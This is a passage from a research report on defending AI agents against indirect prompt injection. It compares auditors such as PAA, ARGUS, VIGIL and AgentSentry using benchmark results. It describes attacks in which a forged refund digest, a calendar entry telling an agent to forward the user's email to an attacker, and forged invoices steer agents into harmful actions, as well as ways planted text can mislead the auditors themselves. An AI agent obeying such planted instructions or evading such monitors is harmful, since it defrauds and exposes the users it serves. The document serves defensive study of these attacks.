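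By default, FIDES treats data from unlabeled tools as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets a label can remove the protection without warning. Microsoft is considering the opposite default. The company also acknowledges that one untrusted report can leave the rest of a run untrusted, and that approval requests give users little detail.

Microsoft has also worked with GitHub to add experimental label tracking to Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. So far, the agent enforces policies for only some of the tools on GitHub's own server and for none on other companies' servers. GitHub's server can label the content it returns from public repositories as untrusted and the content it returns from private ones as trusted. If an employee copies a stranger's text into a private repository, the agent will therefore receive it as trusted.

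## Tests of auditors that check an action's sources before it runs

Provenance rules can't distinguish a forged refund notice from a genuine one in the same channel, so some researchers have built auditors that check each action separately. These auditors usually combine a language model with ordinary code to identify the sources behind an action and assess whether they justify it.

Liu and colleagues set up a common task for comparing auditors. The auditor receives the agent's starting instructions, skills, memory and tools, a record of everything the agent has since sent and received, and one boundary action with every detail filled in. It answers PASS or BLOCK. It doesn't receive the agent's private reasoning, the action's result or any later event, and it isn't told whether the run is under attack. Calls that only read data need no verdict.

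### Why untrusted influence can't justify a block

The simplest auditor would block every action that depends on a source an attacker could have changed. When Liu and colleagues applied this rule to their recorded actions, it blocked at least 99% of the harmful ones but also 84% to 100% of the rest. Agents in clean runs need to read the same files, tool results and skills to do their work. Measures of causal influence can also make legitimate tool use look like an attack, according to the full title of *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026).

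Liu and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can use a source. In value use, the agent takes a detail from the source, such as an amount or an address. In decision steering, the agent relies on the source for its reason to act, or for a rule, permission or exception. The refund attack used decision steering, since the false digest gave the agent its reason to pay.

Using a value from a source can also do harm, for example if an attacker has replaced a supplier's account number. An auditor therefore has to check values against other evidence as well as look for steering.

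### Path-Aligned Attribution

Path-Aligned Attribution (PAA), which Liu and colleagues introduced in October 2026, applies this distinction to each part of an action. It uses existing language models without further training and works as follows:

1. List the sources. Code registers every piece of text in the record and marks whether an attacker could have influenced it. Only the system prompt and the user's request count as out of reach.
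2. Establish what the user authorised. A model lists the requested actions, resources, limits and outputs, and quotes the user's words for each. A file that the user named as a basis for the work gains some authority, but it can't set new goals or grant new permissions.
3. Split the action into elements. These include the operation, the recipient, the amount and each claim in a message.
4. Trace each element. The model identifies where the value came from and what led the agent to choose it, with quotations. It can also quote a message in which the agent adopted a source's claim, which links an early passage to a much later action.
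5. Verify the quotations. Code checks that each one appears in the place the model cited.
6. Judge the use. If no source within an attacker's reach shaped an important element, PAA passes the action. Otherwise, a model judges whether the user's task warranted the use, whether the source steered the agent, whether other evidence contradicts it, and whether it materially changed the action.

The model doesn't give the final verdict. Code blocks the action if at least one use of a source meets this condition:

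verified quotation AND unwarranted use AND material effect AND (unqualified steering OR verified conflict).

Steering is unqualified when the source has no authority to direct the agent in that way. For example, a skill can set rules for how the agent works, but it can't authorise an action by itself. Every part of the condition must hold for the same element, so the auditor can't block an action by combining a doubtful amount with an unrelated claim.

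In the refund case, PAA traces the claim of non-delivery to the digest, finds that the payment record contradicts it, and blocks the third refund. It lets the two permitted refunds through.

Without that contradiction, the block would have depended on the model judging that the digest was steering the agent. A genuine notice with similar wording might then have led to the same verdict, so PAA doesn't fully avoid the problem with labels.

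### How the other auditors differ

*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also traces actions to their sources, but it labels each passage benign or anomalous as the agent reads it. For example, a service charge added to a bill "per compliance policy" is anomalous if the agent never looked up any such policy. ARGUS also builds a graph of what the agent has read and done. Before an action that changes something, it checks whether the benign passages alone support the action's details and whether the action stays within the user's request. If either check fails, ARGUS blocks the action and gives the agent a hint for another try.

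Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS on 320 attacks in which the agent needed outside content to decide what to do. With GPT-4o-mini, ARGUS lowered the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%. The agent completed 87.5% of clean tasks, down from 92.5%, and ARGUS blocked something in 7.5% of those tasks. Treating every passage as benign raised the attack success rate to 25.0%, so most of the protection came from the labels on passages.

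*VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has a model derive fixed limits from the user's request before any outside content can affect them. The system rewrites tool descriptions and results to remove commands, and lets the agent explore several possible plans without carrying them out. A verifier then rejects any plan that breaks the limits or doesn't serve the request.

VIGIL cut the success rate of 959 attacks through tool descriptions, results and error messages from 73.8% to 8.1% with Qwen3-max. The agent both resisted the attack and completed the user's task in only 27.5% of cases, up from 16.0%. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that fixed limits may not suit open-ended tasks, where the agent learns what to do from the data it retrieves. Reconciling refunds is partly such a task.

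A strict comparison with the request can also produce many false alarms. *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) used an isolated model to list the expected tool calls from the user's request alone. Requiring an exact match wrongly blocked 27% of harmless cases in one group and 38% in another, often over differences such as the format of a date. When a second model judged mismatched details, these rates fell to about 1% and 3%. No attack succeeded with either version, but the attacks came from InjecAgent, and PlanGuard can stop many such attacks by rejecting tools that the task doesn't need. That check would not stop the refund attack, which uses a tool the task needs.

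AgentSentry runs an experiment before the action instead of asking a model to explain it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, rerun the agent's latest step with suspect passages removed, without carrying out any tool calls. Let *p*(original) be the share of reruns that propose the same action with the content intact, and *p*(cleaned) the share that propose it after the removal. The main score is

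*S* = *p*(original) − *p*(cleaned).

A positive score means the action depended on the removed passages. AgentSentry considers this score alongside three other checks. One replaces the user's request with a question about whether the content is meant to direct the agent, then tests whether the resulting action disappears after the same removal. The other two test for influence that builds up over several steps or appears late.

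In one test, a calendar entry contained instructions to forward the user's email to an attacker. The agent completed two steps of scheduling the user's lunch, then proposed reading the unread mail. It did not propose this in the cleaned rerun, so AgentSentry removed the instructions and let the agent continue. The agent finished scheduling the lunch without opening any email.

AgentSentry preserves a lot of useful work by continuing the run after an alarm. On AgentDojo's office tasks, it prevented every attack, as did a version that stopped the run at each alarm, but users still got the requested work in 92.3% of attacked tasks with AgentSentry and 55.4% with the version that stopped. Across all of AgentDojo, no attack succeeded in 949 cases on each of three models, and AgentSentry intervened in 2 to 5 of the 97 harmless tasks. Its extra runs more than doubled the average time for harmless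 tasks, from 17 to 38 seconds.

AgentSentry did less well on longer chains. In a separate set of 96 attacks that used delayed triggers, memory or several sources, 11 succeeded, and AgentSentry intervened in 9 of 96 matched harmless runs. Zhang and colleagues also adapted attacks to its methods. Of the 19 that worked on the undefended agent, two also worked on the defended one, and both presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact. The refund digest also presents a false statement as fact, so AgentSentry might miss it.

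### The 3,112-action test

Liu and colleagues compared PAA with VIGIL, ARGUS and AgentDoG-1.5, a small model trained to recognise unsafe agent behaviour. They didn't test AgentSentry. The 3,112 boundary actions came from their matched clean and attacked runs on Claude Code and Codex. Of these, 1,140 advanced an attack and 1,972 did not, including all 1,501 from clean runs. The researchers finalised these labels before running any auditor.

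Each cell in the table gives recall (the share of harmful actions caught), then the false-block rate, both as percentages. The model named beside an auditor powered that auditor, not the agent under review.

| Auditor and its model | All actions, Claude Code | All actions, Codex | Tool calls only, Claude Code | Tool calls only, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAA, Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.1 / 6.0 | 86.0 / 7.7 | 86.9 / 7.0 | 87.5 / 7.1 |
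| ARGUS, Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.1 / 32.5 | 47.3 / 15.8 | 75.4 / 48.1 | 77.8 / 20.0 |
| VIGIL, Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.4 / 14.1 | 30.7 / 22.6 | 29.7 / 20.9 | 50.4 / 28.5 |
| PAA, GPT-5.5 | 88.9 / 21.9 | 67.9 / 14.0 | 91.4 / 18.5 | 77.3 / 14.5 |
| ARGUS, GPT-5.5 | 52.6 / 43.3 | 55.0 / 30.6 | 89.9 / 64.0 | 90.4 / 38.7 |
| VIGIL, GPT-5.5 | 19.6 / 14.4 | 15.1 / 11.8 | 33.5 / 21.3 | 24.8 / 14.9 |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 40.1 / 40.9 | 31.9 / 27.2 | – | – |

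The figures for all actions understate how well ARGUS and VIGIL catch attacks, because neither gives verdicts on final messages and Liu and colleagues counted each missing verdict as a pass. Of the actions, 958 were final messages, and 460 of those were harmful. On tool calls alone, which ARGUS, VIGIL and PAA can all judge, ARGUS with Claude Sonnet 5 caught over three-quarters of the harmful actions. PAA still caught more and had a much lower false-block rate.

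The comparison is less clear with GPT-5.5. On Codex tool calls, ARGUS caught 13 percentage points more of the harmful actions than PAA but also wrongly blocked 24 points more of the harmless ones. On Claude Code, the two caught about the same share of harmful actions, but PAA wrongly blocked 45 points fewer of the harmless ones. A company that considers one bad payment worse than many interruptions might reasonably prefer ARGUS for Codex.

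PAA's own results also depended heavily on the model behind it. Switching from Claude Sonnet 5 to GPT-5.5 raised its false-block rate on Claude Code from 6.0% to 21.9% and cut its recall on Codex from 86.0% to 67.9%. A developer who changes the model would therefore have to measure both rates again.

ARGUS did far worse in this test than in its developers' own. The attacks were harder because Liu and colleagues kept only those that had already succeeded in long runs. Liu and colleagues also replayed recorded actions, so the agent couldn't use ARGUS's hints to try again. AgentDoG-1.5 was at a disadvantage too, because its input limit cut out part of the record for 17% of the Claude Code actions and 42% of the Codex ones. The same researchers designed PAA and the test, so a comparison by another team would be stronger evidence.

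#### Where PAA went wrong

PAA's recall on attacks was lowest in code review, ranging from 33% to 78% depending on the agent and the auditor's model. In 58% of the misses, it judged the planted content's effect too small to matter. In another 35%, it failed to trace the effect fully to its source, typically because it didn't connect a final message to a report the attack had already corrupted.

Some of PAA's false blocks are open to dispute because the user might well have wanted them. In the office-document tasks on Codex, the user had prohibited new files, but the skills required the agent to write one. Liu and colleagues labelled these actions PASS because the conflict was unrelated to the planted attack. PAA with GPT-5.5 blocked 86 of the 91 ordinary actions in this group, citing the user's prohibition. Excluding the whole group lowers PAA's false-block rate on Codex from 7.7% to 5.6%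 with Claude Sonnet 5, and from 14.0% to 7.6% with GPT-5.5.

#### What each part contributes

Liu and colleagues also removed parts of PAA's decision rule and recalculated the verdicts from the model's stored judgements. The table shows the resulting recall and false-block rate for Claude Sonnet 5, in per cent.

| Version of the rule | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Full rule | 86.1 / 6.0 | 86.0 / 7.7 |
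| No test for a material effect | 91.3 / 15.3 | 92.2 / 16.8 |
| No test for conflict with other evidence | 59.2 / 3.4 | 77.0 / 5.5 |
| No test for unqualified steering | 84.7 / 5.8 | 84.2 / 7.7 |
| No check on quotations | 87.8 / 6.9 | 86.2 / 8.1 |
| Model's own risk score of 60 or more | 88.7 / 9.8 | 86.9 / 10.4 |

The test for conflict helped most in catching attacks, and the test for a material effect helped most in preventing false blocks. Dropping the test for steering made little difference, even though the distinction between values and decisions motivates the method. But the tests overlap, since a source that steers the agent wrongly often contradicts other evidence too.

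In the last row, a threshold on the judging model's risk score replaces the whole rule. This version caught slightly more attacks, and its false-block rate was only about 3 to 4 points higher. So most of PAA's performance with Claude Sonnet 5 seems to come from the model's analysis, with the coded rule making it more selective. Liu and colleagues didn't compare PAA with asking the same model a single direct question, so the test doesn't show how much structuring the analysis helps.

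### False alarms when attacks are rare

In the Claude Code part of the test, 44% of the actions advanced an attack, and about 92% of PAA's blocks with Claude Sonnet 5 were correct. Attacks are probably much rarer in ordinary use. If a share *b* of actions advances an attack, and an auditor has recall *R* and false-block rate *F*, the share of its blocks that are correct is

*bR* / [*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*].

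Liu and colleagues don't estimate *b*, so these figures are illustrative. If 1 action in 1,000 advances an attack, an auditor with a recall of 86% and a false-block rate of 6% would, out of 100,000 actions, block 86 of the 100 harmful ones and 5,994 of the other 99,900. About 1 block in 70 would be correct. For half the blocks to be correct at the same recall, the false-block rate would have to fall below 0.09%.

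The 6% also includes ordinary actions from attacked runs, which may be harder to judge than those from clean runs. Liu and colleagues give no separate per-action rate for clean runs, but they report how many of those runs PAA disrupted. With Claude Sonnet 5, PAA withheld a final result in 18 of 240 clean runs on Claude Code (7.5%) and 33 of 239 on Codex (13.8%). It also blocked an earlier action in 5% to 7% of the clean runs that had one to block. At these rates, someone who ran an agent 20 times a day would encounter false blocks nearly every day.

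How much false blocks matter depends on what happens after them. If users have to review each block, they may start approving actions without looking, a risk that both CaMeL's developers and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describe. If the agent can try another way, a false block may only delay the task.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier that checks each tool call for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. The classifier isn't a test of source-based auditing because its criteria concern what an action does, not its sources.

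### Replays and live runs

Liu and colleagues replayed the recorded runs to find the first action PAA would have blocked. With Claude Sonnet 5, that action was harmful in 87.5% of the attacked runs on Claude Code and 88.7% of those on Codex, and the block usually came at the earliest opportunity. In about 5%, the first blocked action was an ordinary one.

These are opportunities to intervene rather than prevented attacks, because a recorded run can't show what the agent would do after a real block. It might drop the bad claim and finish its work, or it might propose the same payment in another form. The developers' own tests of ARGUS, VIGIL and AgentSentry do include what the agent did next, but none used these attacks on Claude Code and Codex.

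PAA typically adds three or four model requests and 64,000 to 71,000 tokens of processing to a run for each boundary action. On Codex, VIGIL typically made 31 requests per action and ARGUS made 14 to 32.

### Attacks on the auditor

Liu and colleagues assume that the auditor is trustworthy, although its model reads the same attacker-written text as the agent. Checking quotations stops the model from citing passages that don't exist, but planted text could still lead the model to judge that a use was warranted or an effect too small to matter. An attacker might also try to provoke false blocks. Liu and colleagues measured neither risk. They expect PAA to miss steering that passes for ordinary data when nothing else in the record contradicts it.

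Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS against people who knew its full design and could see why it had blocked each earlier attack. The attack success rate rose only from 3.8% to 5.9%, but for false instructions in a handover from one agent to another, it rose from 2.5% to 15.0%. The attackers rewrote each attack only once, so attackers who could keep revising against ARGUS's responses might do better. In one successful attack, a forged invoice was the only evidence of where to send a payment. ARGUS can't tell whether a document is authentic, so it found a consistent chain of support for the attacker's account.

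Some defenses show the auditor less of the attacker's text. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) gives its auditing model a structured record and truncates each piece of text in it to 512 bytes. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) withholds tool outputs altogether. Simple code in that system compares each call with a plan based on the user's request. A reasoning model then reviews the calls that remain flagged, using only the request, the plan and the earlier calls.

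Withholding tool outputs from the auditor protects it from misleading text but also removes evidence. In the refund case, the digest could not mislead an auditor without tool outputs, but that auditor also couldn't compare the digest with the payment record, which is how PAA establishes that the claim is false. It would have to decide from the request and the earlier calls whether a third refund was plausible, and a third refund would often seem plausible for an agent whose job is to reconcile refunds.
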